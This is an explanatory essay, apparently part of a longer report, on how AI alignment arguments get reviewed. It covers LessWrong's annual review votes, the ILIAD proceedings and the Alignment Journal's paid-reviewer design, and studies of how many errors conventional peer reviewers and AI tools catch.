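Votes in the review of 2018 posts were only partly related to the karma those posts already had, so the review did more than repeat the existing ranking. A reader calculated a correlation of 0.36 between karma and the vote, or 0.43 without one unusual post. Squaring these numbers gives the share of the variation in votes associated with karma, which is 13% with that post and 18% without it.

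Oliver Habryka reported in *2019 Review* (2021) that karma and review votes had correlated little in either of the first two years. He called this an important check on whether the review was worth the effort, and he trusted the review's results much more than a list of posts sorted by karma.

The low correlation shows that the vote differs from karma, but not that it is better. Scores that depend on about 17 voters are noisy, and noise also lowers the correlation. Some of the difference may still be an improvement. Votes rose with karma up to about 150 karma, but the relationship was much weaker beyond that. A commenter suspected that very popular posts had gained some of their karma just because they were already popular.

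Voters heavily marked down the unusual post, *Affordance Widths*, because of who had written it. One reviewer described the author as a pariah and noted that other fields remove authors' names so that reviewers can judge only the work. LessWrong hid the names on the voting page in the first year but later stopped. Arnold pointed out that people learn who wrote a post as soon as they open it.

### How the critiques ranked

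Several of the posts from the disputes described above have been through the review, on both sides.

| Post | Year | Place in the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Shah, *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* | 2018 | 12th of 75 |
| Hubinger and colleagues, *Risks from Learned Optimization* | 2019 | 2nd of 116 |
| Turner, *Reward is not the optimization target* | 2022 | 5th of 168 |
| Carlsmith, *Scheming AIs* | 2023 | 28th of 214 |
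| Wentworth and Lorell, *Why Not Subagents?* | 2023 | 79th of 214 |
| Thornley, *There are no coherence theorems* | 2023 | 200th of 214 |

Shah's post also came fifth among the 20 posts about AI. Two of the posts that critics had attacked, Yudkowsky's on coherence and Turner's on power-seeking, were in the 2019 review but missed its top 15.

Shah and Turner did very well with posts that told readers they had been making a mistake, so the community was willing to reward criticism of its own arguments. Thornley did badly with a post of the same kind, but this may not mean that voters thought he was wrong.

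One review suggests a different explanation. The reviewer had heard many arguments against deriving expected utility from axioms, had never found them especially useful, and wrote that Thornley's post was no exception. Someone could accept every step of Thornley's argument and still make this complaint, because it is about the value of the exercise. By contrast, Daniel Filan wrote that the main point of Shah's post was true and that its first section proved it. He thought the point mattered because it limited which arguments for worrying about goal-directed AI could be valid. The title seemed less true to him, since an agent that can't be talked into giving away unlimited money already has some degree of goal-direction.

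Carlsmith's high ranking doesn't mean that voters accepted the counting argument either, since he had not endorsed its strict version. A reviewer praised his report for collecting the main considerations on both sides, which had for years been scattered across many posts and mixed with bad arguments. The reviewer had used it to think more clearly about their own research.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* went through the review of posts from 2024, where Steven Byrnes's reply to it led one reviewer to lower a provisional vote. The discussion phase is meant to let arguments change votes, but there are few records of this happening. Carlsmith, whose report the post had criticized, won that year's review with a different piece and had six posts in the top 50.

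### Importance or correctness?

In 2019, Arnold first planned to have people vote separately on which posts seemed useful and which seemed "epistemically sound". The actual vote gave each post a single score.

The instructions since then have been about importance. For posts from 2023, a vote of 1 meant that a post was good, 4 that it was quite important and 9 that it was "a crucial piece of intellectual progress". Habryka's *Vote in the LessWrong Review* (2024) told voters that their votes would signal which posts were most important. Correctness matters somewhat under these instructions, because a false claim is unlikely to be crucial progress. But a voter can follow them and still give a high vote to a post with a flawed argument, because it started a good discussion or gave people a useful word.

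In the results for 2022, voters ranked posts on both sides of a dispute highly. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, came first, and Paul Christiano's reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, came third. Both posts can be important even though they can't both be right where they disagree.

A post can rank well even after its author has withdrawn some of its claims. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which criticised the hope that studying the inside of neural networks would make AI safe, came 26th of 214. In a self-review, its author was still happy to have written it but said some of its claims were now incorrect. New methods, especially one for splitting a network's activity into recognisable features, had made the field look more promising.

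In the same year, a reviewer cast the strongest possible vote against a post about dishonesty among vegan advocates, saying it too often misrepresented the people it quoted. The reviewer asked the post's supporters whether they had checked its sources. The post finished in the top 50, whereas a journal editor could have delayed publication until someone had checked the sources.

The score is a total, not an average, so it also depends on how many people have read the post. A difficult post that gets 4 from each of ten readers scores 40, while an easier one that gets 2 from each of thirty readers scores 60. This puts technical work such as Thornley's at a disadvantage, whatever its quality.

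The written reviews are a better place to look for judgements of correctness. In the guidance for reviewers, Arnold asks whether a post makes accurate claims, how the reviewer knows, and whether the reviewer could test part of it. Arnold also discourages reviewers from merely saying that a post is great or overrated.

### Posts that reviewers tested or changed

Some claims are easier to test in hindsight. A 2023 discussion of how to make money from AI had named particular shares, so reviewers later looked up their returns, which no referee could have done when the post appeared. One calculated that a participant's six suggestions would have returned about 60% a year, far more than the US stock market. Another took most of the companies named in the post and found a return of about 36% in 2024, roughly the same as the market. The two reviewers tested different lists, but either result is more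 informative than a vote.

Other reviews led authors to revise. Besides Turner's rewrite, Arnold made major edits to his 2018 post *Being a Robust Agent* and changed its title after long arguments about which quality it was describing. In a self-review of a 2023 post on whether attention spans were declining, the writer reported that newer research had found that adults' attention spans had plausibly increased. He was unhappy that he hadn't updated the post in the meantime.

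Daniel Kokotajlo's review of his own 2019 post, *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, was long enough to be a separate post. He had argued in 2019 that even if AI improves gradually, one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a lead big enough to overpower everyone else. He published the review on 10 January 2021, just before voting began, and it received 16 comments.

In the same year, the best discussion of *Thoughts on Human Models* began only after voting had ended. The post had warned against making AI safe by giving it very good models of people. A reader was surprised by its low ranking and called it one of the five or so most important posts of the past five years for people working on AI. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote it, was less surprised. He had been trying to promote the idea for years, but had no good answer when people asked what they should do instead.

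Another researcher then went through the post's arguments one at a time. One argument was that if an AI has never learned about people, we can use our own preferences as an independent check on what it does. The critic replied that an AI that acts on our preferences must already have some information about them, and that designing the AI well matters far more than the extra check. The critic accepted the post's point about manipulation, but disagreed that the overall risk was comparable to the risk of failing to align AI at all.

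Garrabrant reread the post and decided it probably hadn't given his real reason. He now wrote that it is very hard to separate safe from dangerous reasoning about people. He thought it may be easier to build a system that thinks only about something like better transistors, and to notice if it starts thinking about people at all. The discussion then moved to whether particular training methods would teach an AI to manipulate anyone.

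This serious review improved a serious argument, but it came too late to affect the result. The reader who had started it regretted not writing a review in time. He was a colleague of Garrabrant's and didn't do alignment research himself, so he had thought his opinion should carry little weight. The annual review has no editor who could have asked a specialist instead.

### Errors found later

Each year's posts are reviewed only once, when they are between one and two years old. That is long enough to catch a misreading or a failed prediction, but several of the important objections in these disputes took longer to appear. Thornley published his in 2023, two years after the vote on Yudkowsky's account of coherence. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 came out in 2026, more than two years after Turner's post on reward took fifth place.

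In 2019, Arnold liked the idea that later reviews might reconsider earlier winners if LessWrong had something like science's replication crisis, in which many published findings failed when other researchers repeated the work. The yearly format has no step for doing this. A 2023 post that reported an error in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book by Yudkowsky, came 113th, and its reviewer remarked that LessWrong has no great system for handling alleged flaws in older posts.

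The most recent results, for posts from 2024, appeared on 7 February 2026. Every review so far has opened between 21 November and 5 December, so the next one, for posts from 2025, should open by early December 2026. The team has doubted whether one process suits every subject, and in January 2023 it began asking users what a proper review of alignment research would look like.

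## Attempts to add formal review, from 2023 to the Alignment Journal

In January 2023, the LessWrong post *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review* reported that many people wished the field had more of a review process. It named Rohin Shah and Redwood Research's Buck Shlegeris among those who had discussed this with the site's team. Both replied that they doubted it would work. Over the next three years, other researchers set up a conference proceedings and then a journal, both designed to supply what they thought the forums lacked.

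### Could reviewers see what authors missed?

Shah agreed that a lot of alignment writing was confused, or stated its points without arguing for them. But he thought reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors, which seemed unlikely to him. He also expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth doing, though he usually found comments on the details more useful. Shlegeris said he also doubted that reviewers would reason better than authors.

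Another commenter answered that reviewers don't have to make fewer mistakes than authors, only different ones. If a draft contains 100 errors and its author catches 70, a reviewer who catches only half of all errors will still find about 15 of the remaining 30, as long as the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the author's. A reviewer who misses everything the author misses will find none of the 30.

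Shah accepted that he had overstated his point, but he still didn't expect reviewers to catch the problems. The earlier cases support both sides. A commenter found the flaw in Elliott Thornley's rule for avoiding money pumps, and Shah himself helped find the mistake in Alex Turner's reading of his power-seeking theorem. Thornley and Turner were competent but had missed something. But hardly any of Turner's readers objected to treating optimal policies as a guide to trained systems, probably because they shared the assumption.

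One participant proposed splitting each review into two parts, one on whether the research was important and one on its methods and details. The participant thought academic referees do both, while forum discussions mostly cover importance. Shah replied that academic referees mostly concentrate on details, and otherwise usually just confirm that a paper is new and addresses a recognised problem. He predicted that an annual review for the Alignment Forum would assess details poorly, because forum comments already did and typical commenters didn't know enough machine learning to judge a technical paper.

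Shah described his view of the idea as mixed, and wrote that his enthusiasm would depend on who the reviewers were, how much time they spent, what incentives they had and what happened afterwards.

### Reviews that nobody else reads

A member of the site's team found Shah and Shlegeris's position frustrating, because they presumably reasoned better than the writers they complained about and could have written good reviews themselves. The team member suspected that the two were too busy and expected little to come of writing reviews, and conceded that they might be right to spend their time elsewhere.

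Shah answered that he did write technical reviews, including several in the previous six months, but guessed that they had little value for anyone except the authors. Most of the work he was optimistic about appeared in papers, and he sent comments on those privately. Making the comments public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to explain himself to readers with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard.

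His estimate helps explain why so much criticism stayed in private documents. A private comment takes little effort and may improve the draft, but later readers never learn what the expert thought was wrong. If public reviews take ten times the effort, experts are unlikely to write many of them out of goodwill alone.

Some of the thread was about disagreements too deep for any review to settle. One commenter suggested that researchers from opposing schools should spend six months working only on these disagreements. Shah guessed that he had already spent about that long on such debates, though with many different people, and thought the main difficulty was finding an approach that would make progress. The team member pointed to a series of published dialogues involving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The dialogues had changed many readers' minds, but mostly not the participants'.

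A more radical critic thought LessWrong was probably worse for AI safety research than academic publishing, and wanted the Alignment Forum to add structured reviews and rank work by the reviewers' ratings instead of karma. One of the forum's developers admitted to neglecting its design for quite a while.

Another participant had been considering a separate journal with paid reviewers, which would reject unsuitable papers within a week and return first reviews within two weeks. At existing venues, four months counted as fast, few referees knew the field, and many put in little effort. Some people had told the participant that alignment researchers already got enough feedback from colleagues and the forum. The participant doubted this because criticism from people who think differently is uncomfortable to receive and takes work to use, so authors probably seek too little of it.

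### Nine papers in eight months

About 120 people attended ILIAD, a conference on the mathematical side of alignment, in Berkeley in August and September 2024. Its organisers used it to try out formal review. They thought academic journals were a poor fit for abstract and long-term work on alignment, and that machine-learning conferences favoured problems researchers could test on current models.

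*Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), the organisers' account of the experiment, also records complaints from both sides. Some academics thought alignment research was sloppy, ignored earlier literature and did not engage with its strongest critics. Some alignment researchers thought academia was slow, overly impressed by credentials and reluctant to criticise misleading work in public. The organisers found substantial truth in many of these complaints. The disputes over coherence fit the academics' complaint about earlier literature quite well, since philosophers and economists had published the main objections long before.

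The first issue contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months, which the organisers called "silly" because they thought it should take two at most. Everyone who submitted a paper had to review two others, chosen at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers also struggled to apply a consistent standard, and they found the work a burden because it was not the main priority for any of them.

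They were pleased with the overall quality of the submissions and with the number, which had been their biggest worry, so there was some demand for formal review. But random assignment removed one of a journal's main advantages over a forum, which is that an editor can look for a reviewer who knows the subject. Forum commenters at least choose posts that interest them, and forum readers had caught Turner's 2019 mistake within weeks.

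By 2025, alignment researchers also had a mainstream alternative in AAAI, one of the large general conferences on AI, which published a *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment*. Full papers were due on 1 August 2025 and final decisions 14 weeks later, on 8 November, with one week in October for authors to respond to reviewers. This was far quicker than the first ILIAD proceedings, but an author who missed the deadline would have to wait for another conference.

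### Paid reviews and a second abstract

For the second issue, linked to the August 2025 conference, the ILIAD organisers offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. Papers averaged 2.5 reviews at about $300 each. Including $100 for an extra task described below, the total cost was about $850 a paper.

The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors after the conference. Perhaps the organisers should have paid for the whole exchange, or the conference may simply have given everyone a deadline. By April 2026, the organisers hadn't yet paid or surveyed the reviewers, so the trial provides little evidence about whether money improved the reviews.

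The organisers also asked the reviewer to write a "reviewer abstract" explaining what the paper does, what its weaknesses are and who should read it. This appears beside the author's own abstract. The organisers thought it wasteful for experts to spend hours on a paper and then tell the public only whether it had passed. They instructed reviewers to describe a deficiency instead of just calling something weak, so that readers could judge for themselves.

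One accepted paper presented a mathematical model of how AI systems acquire general abilities as they get larger. According to the author's abstract, these abilities emerge abruptly once a system passes a certain size. The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, agreed that this was the most important result, but pointed out that nothing in the model learns. It calculates the best way to divide a fixed capacity between specialized and general skills, and leaves out training and the supply of data. Saurous also thought it unclear how much to trust the model.

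Readers of Turner's power-seeking theorems needed this kind of warning. His paper did state that it was about optimal policies, but an outside expert's explanation of what that left out, printed beside the abstract, would have been much harder to miss, provided the reviewer had noticed the problem.

Daniel Herrmann, who reviewed a paper on decision theory by Abram Demski, warned that its theorems rest on strong assumptions and that mathematicians might find the proofs "anticlimactic". He thought the paper's main contribution was clarifying a concept. The organisers had worried that authors would fight over such remarks, but there was very little conflict.

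### The Alignment Journal

In early 2026, managing editors Jess Riedel, a physicist, and Dan MacKinlay, a former government research scientist, announced a permanent successor, the Alignment Journal. It is free to read and peer-reviewed, and it covers the basic science of how AI systems work and how people can predict and steer them.

Riedel, MacKinlay and three others argued in *An alignment journal*, published in April 2026, that the forums weren't enough. They called the feedback there "extremely uneven and illegible". By illegible, they meant that outsiders can't easily tell whether or how a piece has been checked. Universities and other institutions also treat forum reviews as informal, so experts usually get no professional credit for writing them.

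Their tentative pay scale rewards effort and speed. A reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week before a four-week deadline. Writing the reviewer abstract would earn $300. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would therefore pay $600:

$100 + (20 × $20) + $100 = $600.

An excellent review of the same paper, delivered two weeks early by the person who also writes the abstract, would pay $1,500:

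2 × $500 + $200 + $300 = $1,500.

The editors thought paying reviewers an average of about $3,000 a paper was reasonable, since a typical American research paper costs between $50,000 and $200,000 to produce. Payment may persuade busy experts to write the detailed reviews that Shah thought the forums lacked. But reviewers may suspect that editors pay more for favourable reports, and editors may be generous to their friends. Many government researchers, including staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, can't accept payment, so the journal plans to let reviewers give the money to charity. The editors said they would change or drop the scheme if it went wrong.

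An editor at the journal searches for suitable reviewers, but the journal also lists papers publicly while they are under review. Anyone can offer to review one, and an editor decides whether the volunteer is qualified. Open volunteering might have recruited the reader of *Thoughts on Human Models* who doubted his own expertise and spoke up only after LessWrong's annual vote.

Reviewers remain anonymous while they discuss a paper with its authors, and the discussion stays private. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the reviewers' names by default. Anonymity should make it easier to criticise a well-known colleague, and the prospect of being named gives reviewers a reason to be careful before recommending a paper. The editors acknowledged that nothing similar restrains a reviewer who gets a good paper rejected.

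Authors can object to the wording of the reviewer abstract, but if the reviewers and editors won't change it, the only way to keep it from appearing is to withdraw the paper. On LessWrong, by contrast, an author with enough karma can delete a critic's comment and leave the post up.

The journal will also let authors and reviewers use AI freely, as long as they take responsibility for what they write and reviewers disclose their use of it. In their 2026 plans, the editors wanted AI to look for mistakes that an expert could quickly confirm. The wrong percentage in Turner's rewritten post is a mistake of that kind. Reviewers would see a separate AI report only after submitting their own, so that they didn't all start from the same opinion.

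### Which arguments could get in?

The journal accepts a paper if its claims are correct, it adds to our understanding of intelligent systems, and it would be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Papers must state important caveats prominently, and in the abstract if they are serious enough. These requirements go further than LessWrong's annual vote, which combined importance and truth in a single score.

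The Alignment Journal asks that a submission's main claim still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared. The claim can be a theorem or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The journal also asks for more negative results, such as counterexamples, refutations of published work and failed attempts to make an idea mathematical.

Much of the criticism in the earlier disputes would fit this description. Shah's objection to coherence arguments includes a construction that anyone can check, and the journal doesn't require strict novelty, so it might have accepted the post even though a philosophy paper had already made the technical point. Evan Hubinger's talk on deceptive alignment would have needed to explain more clearly what he was counting.

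The rules exclude position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, shallow surveys, and tests of AI behaviour that bring no theoretical or conceptual advance. Authors must also post their work on a recognised preprint site, with few exceptions, so a LessWrong post alone normally won't qualify.

The ILIAD organisers had considered two features that would have helped with errors found years later. Authors could have updated a published paper almost instantly, with the reviewed version still available, and the journal could have sent a paper back to reviewers if someone found a problem. The Alignment Journal has instead made the published article a permanent, unchanging version of record. This gives people something stable to cite, and university authors may need it for their careers. But while Turner could put a warning at the top of his old post himself, an author in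 the journal would need another way to tell readers that a correct paper had turned out to be misleading.

### Attention, prestige and philosophy

In the 2023 thread, one commenter feared that a separate journal would divide researchers' attention, and preferred paying for good reviews on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Researchers already had to follow preprints, company blogs and personal websites, and the commenter wanted all the relevant work to appear in one place. The participant who had proposed a journal sympathised, but didn't think starting something new would be very hard.

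The concern is serious for a small field, because the best critics may have less time for public comments if they write confidential reports for a journal. The reviewer abstract makes part of their criticism public, but only for papers the journal accepts. The most useful criticism may be of a rejected paper, and forum readers won't see it unless the reviewer publishes it elsewhere.

The managing editors wrote in their announcement that a badly run journal could become a "status-chasing bottleneck" or simply waste researchers' time. But they also wanted editors, authors and reviewers to gain status from their work for the journal, since experts who get no credit for reviewing tend not to do it. One commenter wished them luck in resisting the incentives that had damaged academic publishing. Another complained that the announcement's vocabulary was aimed at LessWrong readers and might put off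 other academics.

Someone also asked what would happen if AI companies offered money, hoping to make their own kind of research more prestigious. An organiser replied that the risk of bias seemed greater than the benefit. A pooled charitable fund is paying for the journal's first year, and NTT Research, a corporate laboratory, provides support in kind. However, Benjamin Van Roy, one of the senior editors, leads a team at Google DeepMind, and some of the advisers work there or at OpenAI. The journal will therefore need good rules on conflicts of interest whoever funds it, and as of April 2026 it hadn't settled them.

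The hardest objection came from a commenter who believed that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical. The commenter asked whether the journal would take very speculative philosophy, including ideas that weren't yet clear even to their author. An organiser answered that the journal could review a subject well only if it had a good editor for it, and that a new technical journal could lose credibility if people thought it was soft. But the organiser also saw no point in a journal that excluded the work that mattered, and asked for examples of philosophical papers it should be willing to publish.

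The journal's scope, as announced later in 2026, includes decision theory and moral philosophy, and the philosopher Seth Lazar is one of its eight senior editors. But an idea that isn't clear to its author is unlikely to count as "precise enough to be wrong". That standard is sensible for certifying an argument, but it would exclude many arguments when criticism could help them most. The forums can publish ideas that early, and the ILIAD organisers thought authors might still post their papers there for public comment.

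Some of the journal's editors and advisers have already done this sort of checking on the forums. Vanessa Kosoy, a senior editor, and Shah found the problem in Turner's power-seeking post. Paul Christiano, one of seven advisers, questioned Turner's forecast about reward. Another adviser, Marcus Hutter, co-wrote the *AI Magazine* article that reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Turner's.

### The first submissions

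The managing editors had hoped to take their first papers in April 2026 at the earliest. They first invited selected authors, then opened the journal to everyone in October. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced the opening in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October. By then, the journal was calling its reviewer abstracts "review summaries".

The Alignment Journal doesn't appear to have published a paper yet. Its homepage lists four papers under review, which need nine reviewers in total and have three. Two of the papers have none. The editors eventually want to publish papers about a month after submission, but they warned that they would be slower at first.

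*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, one of the papers still waiting for its first reviewer, addresses an old fear from the forums that an AI pushing hard towards a slightly wrong version of human values will cause a catastrophe. Shah questioned a simple form of this in 2018 with his example of a stubbed toe, where a small error in a utility function does very little harm. The paper is an attempt to work out mathematically how accurate an AI's values would have to be, and which features of human values make small errors disastrous.

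## What conventional peer review catches, and what outside critics say forums lack

The Alignment Journal's editors hope that paid referees will find problems that forum readers miss. Few alignment arguments have gone through both kinds of review, so the two are hard to compare directly. But in other fields, researchers have found that referees usually catch fewer than half of the problems.

### Planted errors

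In 1998, Godlee et al. took a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed this number.

A larger trial ten years later had much the same result. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers from the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some received training after the first paper, but it helped only slightly. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, later looked at ten studies of training and also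 concluded that it may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

Journals normally use more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of finding any given error, all three will miss it about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so together they will find about two-thirds of the errors. Real reviewers probably do worse because they tend to notice the same things. In all three *BMJ* papers, the error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, which means that patients did not have a fair chance of ending up in either group of a trial.

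Reviewers can stop a bad paper by finding one serious error, so counting how many errors they find somewhat understates their usefulness. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper had noticed the biased randomisation, compared with less than 40% of the others. But medical trials go wrong in well-known ways that a referee can check one by one, and nobody has a similar checklist for arguments about what a superintelligent AI would want.

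### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, the conference that accepted Alex Turner's power-seeking theorems, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014, looked back at it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs reported the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

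| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers sent to both committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 51% |

The second and fourth rows look very different because committees reject most submissions. In 2021, both committees accepted 99 papers and both rejected 462, while authors withdrew 118 after seeing the first reviews. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, for a total of 401 acceptances. In 203 of those cases, the other committee rejected the paper.

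The overall rate of disagreement also understates how uncertain the result is for a borderline paper. If each committee has a probability *p* of accepting a paper, the chance that they disagree is

2p(1 − p).

Two committees deciding independently would disagree 9.5% of the time on a weak paper with a 5% chance of acceptance, and 50% of the time on a paper with a 50% chance. In the second case, the author cannot use one committee's decision to predict the other's.

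The organisers asked the senior reviewers in charge of the papers with split decisions in 2021 why the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of the answers, the reviewers said the paper could have gone either way. In another 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did they think the other committee was right. The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One picked 29 for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

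In a few disagreements, one committee found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. NeurIPS eventually rejected four papers for what it considered fatal flaws, although one committee had wanted to accept them. With only one committee, each paper's acceptance would have depended on which group of reviewers got it.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of a reviewer's score is personal opinion. They divided each score into the quality reviewers agree on, the reviewer's general generosity, and the reviewer's own view of that paper. After they removed generosity, the other two parts varied by almost the same amount (1.28 and 1.27), so about half of the remaining variation was opinion that other reviewers didn't share. So it was fairly normal for two referees to love Turner's work and a third to dislike it.

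Cortes and Lawrence also followed what happened to the papers over the next seven years. Reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with the number of citations among accepted papers and a weak correlation among rejected ones, which suggests that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. Neither citations nor agreement between committees is a good measure of whether a paper is right. They pointed out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references.

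### Errors in papers that passed

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from the conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR. GPT-5 found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. The average for NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

The researchers checked 316 of these alleged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the program found 60% of them. If both rates held for the whole sample, the average paper would contain about 6.5 real mistakes (4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.6).

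Most of the 263 confirmed mistakes were minor, such as giving the number of steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. The researchers considered 86 of them substantive, meaning they could change a result or seriously mislead a reader. That share is probably higher than in published papers generally, because the team had picked papers in which the program had already flagged something substantive.

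One of the worst examples was a theorem in a 2021 paper about graph neural networks, which process sets of linked points. According to the theorem, two different graphs always get different summaries under certain conditions. A member of Bianchi's team disproved it with two tiny graphs. The first has two unlinked points labelled 0 and 2, which the network relabels as 1 and 3. The second has points labelled 1 and 3, which the network relabels as 0 and 2. Each summary combines the old and new labels without recording which is which, so both are 0, 1, 2 and 3. In another paper, a mistake about probability invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

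People have found similar problems without AI. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) mentions an earlier manual check that found demonstrable errors in 22 of 49 papers.

Published errors can also last a long time. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) discusses three economics papers whose mistakes its author had helped to correct or point out. A faulty proof from 1992 was not corrected until 2023, while one from 2019 was corrected a year later. The third paper, from 2018, used the word "bubble" inconsistently, and nobody proved until 2025 that its model contained no bubbles in the usual sense. The author chose these cases because he knew them well, so we can't infer the typical delay from them. But they make the sixteen years that forum writers spent misdescribing coherence theorems look less unusual.

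### The case against relying on forums

The philosopher David Thorstad defended peer review in a June 2023 essay about effective altruism (EA), a year before his working paper on the power-seeking theorems. EA is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to do good. It funds much of the work on AI safety, and many of its members write on the same forums.

Thorstad objected that many of the movement's most important writings appear on blogs and forums devoted to a single cause, such as AI alignment. Nobody selects the commenters for their expertise, and few have spent years studying the subject. They can't easily be anonymous in a small community, so they have reason to be gentle with people whose friendship or money they may need. They also comment after publication, when they can no longer make the author change anything. Thorstad estimates that he spends about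 four hours on a blog post, which nobody vets, and four months on a paper.

He cited a survey in which 89% of researchers said peer review had improved their last paper, and a study of four top economics journals in which the papers that referees liked best later got more citations. This is decent evidence that authors find referees helpful and that referees can predict which papers people will use. Neither finding shows that referees catch most errors, and the NeurIPS figures suggest that the link with citations varies by field.

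The evidence on anonymity is mixed. In an article defending signed reviews, Godlee reported that four of five trials had found no difference in quality, and the fifth had found that signed reviews were better. But signing made more people refuse to review. This could be a serious problem in a small field, because the critics with the most to lose may be the ones who refuse.

Thorstad's strongest point is that referees can insist on changes before a text is published. When Eliezer Yudkowsky republished his account of coherence in 2019, a referee could have insisted that he answer Rohin Shah's objection first.

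*Doing EA Better*, an anonymous post by about ten members of the movement, had already made a broader complaint in January 2023. It argued that EA relied too much on blog posts by prominent members who had little relevant expertise, often overlooked major areas of scholarship, and didn't consult outside experts. The critics considered such posts no substitute for studies reviewed by independent specialists.

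They also thought the movement welcomed only "shallow" criticism, such as a proposal to rate some charity programme 12% higher. They thought people could lose their funding for "deep" criticism, which questions basic beliefs or important people. Their main example was a pseudonymous entry to a contest for criticism of EA. It warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, and it won nothing. Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, collapsed soon afterwards.

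The response to their own post was more encouraging. The EA Forum's *Community epistemic health* page lists it with 270 points and 384 comments. One reader asked for at least one concrete example of a good deep critique that people hadn't considered properly. The request was reasonable, but critics who stayed silent for fear of losing their funding would have left no critique to cite.

The distinction between shallow and deep criticism fits the alignment forums only partly. Shah and Turner criticized beliefs that prominent people held and still did well in LessWrong's annual review, but they already belonged to the community and wrote in its language. Their success is much weaker evidence of how the forums would treat a stranger who made the same objections in another discipline's language.

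### The case for open criticism

A referee's work normally ends when the journal makes its decision, whereas a forum argument can continue for years. Katja Grace answered Shah more than two years after his post, and Turner added a warning to his own work after three and a half years. Forum critics also don't need an invitation, and no editor would have known to ask the commenter who found the flaw in Elliott Thornley's rule for avoiding money pumps.

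Defenders of the forums also doubt that ordinary referees would have understood the subject. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". An editor seeking a referee for an alignment paper in 2012 might have found a decision theorist who knew nothing about AI, or an AI researcher who thought the question was silly. The decision theorist could still have helped with coherence theorems.

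Forums are also faster than peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time when companies keep releasing new models. The article praises LessWrong and the Alignment Forum for quick, detailed, good-faith discussions that are rare in traditional venues. But it also argues that because the field is insular, its ideas don't get the scrutiny they deserve.

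Some reasons for avoiding journals were less principled. In 2023, Krueger wrote on LessWrong that AI safety researchers outside universities had told him that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The second reason is close to what *Doing EA Better* criticized.

The main weakness of open criticism is that nobody has to provide it. When NeurIPS released its initial reviews in 2021, 99.7% of submissions had at least three, while most LessWrong posts never get one in the site's annual review. A published paper can also receive open criticism later, for example on the website PubPeer, where anyone can raise concerns about it. So the strongest arguments for open criticism support using it alongside referees rather than instead of them.

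### Matching readers to faults

The most serious faults in the alignment arguments were missing premises, which are especially hard to notice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting important passages, and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed a statement that the paper reported everything measured, and no system pointed out that some measures might have been left out.

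Referees at *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most demanding journals in its field, miss gaps too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted check of 50 theorems found seven papers that had left out an assumption without which the theorem was false. Most of these assumptions were trivial, unlike the ones missing from the coherence argument. But specialists may miss both kinds because they fill them in mentally as they read.

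A forum has some advantages with this kind of fault. Shah, Grace and John Wentworth needed long exchanges to find out which assumption they disagreed about, and a journal rarely gives a referee and an author space for exchanges that long. But a journal editor can choose a referee who doesn't share the author's assumptions.

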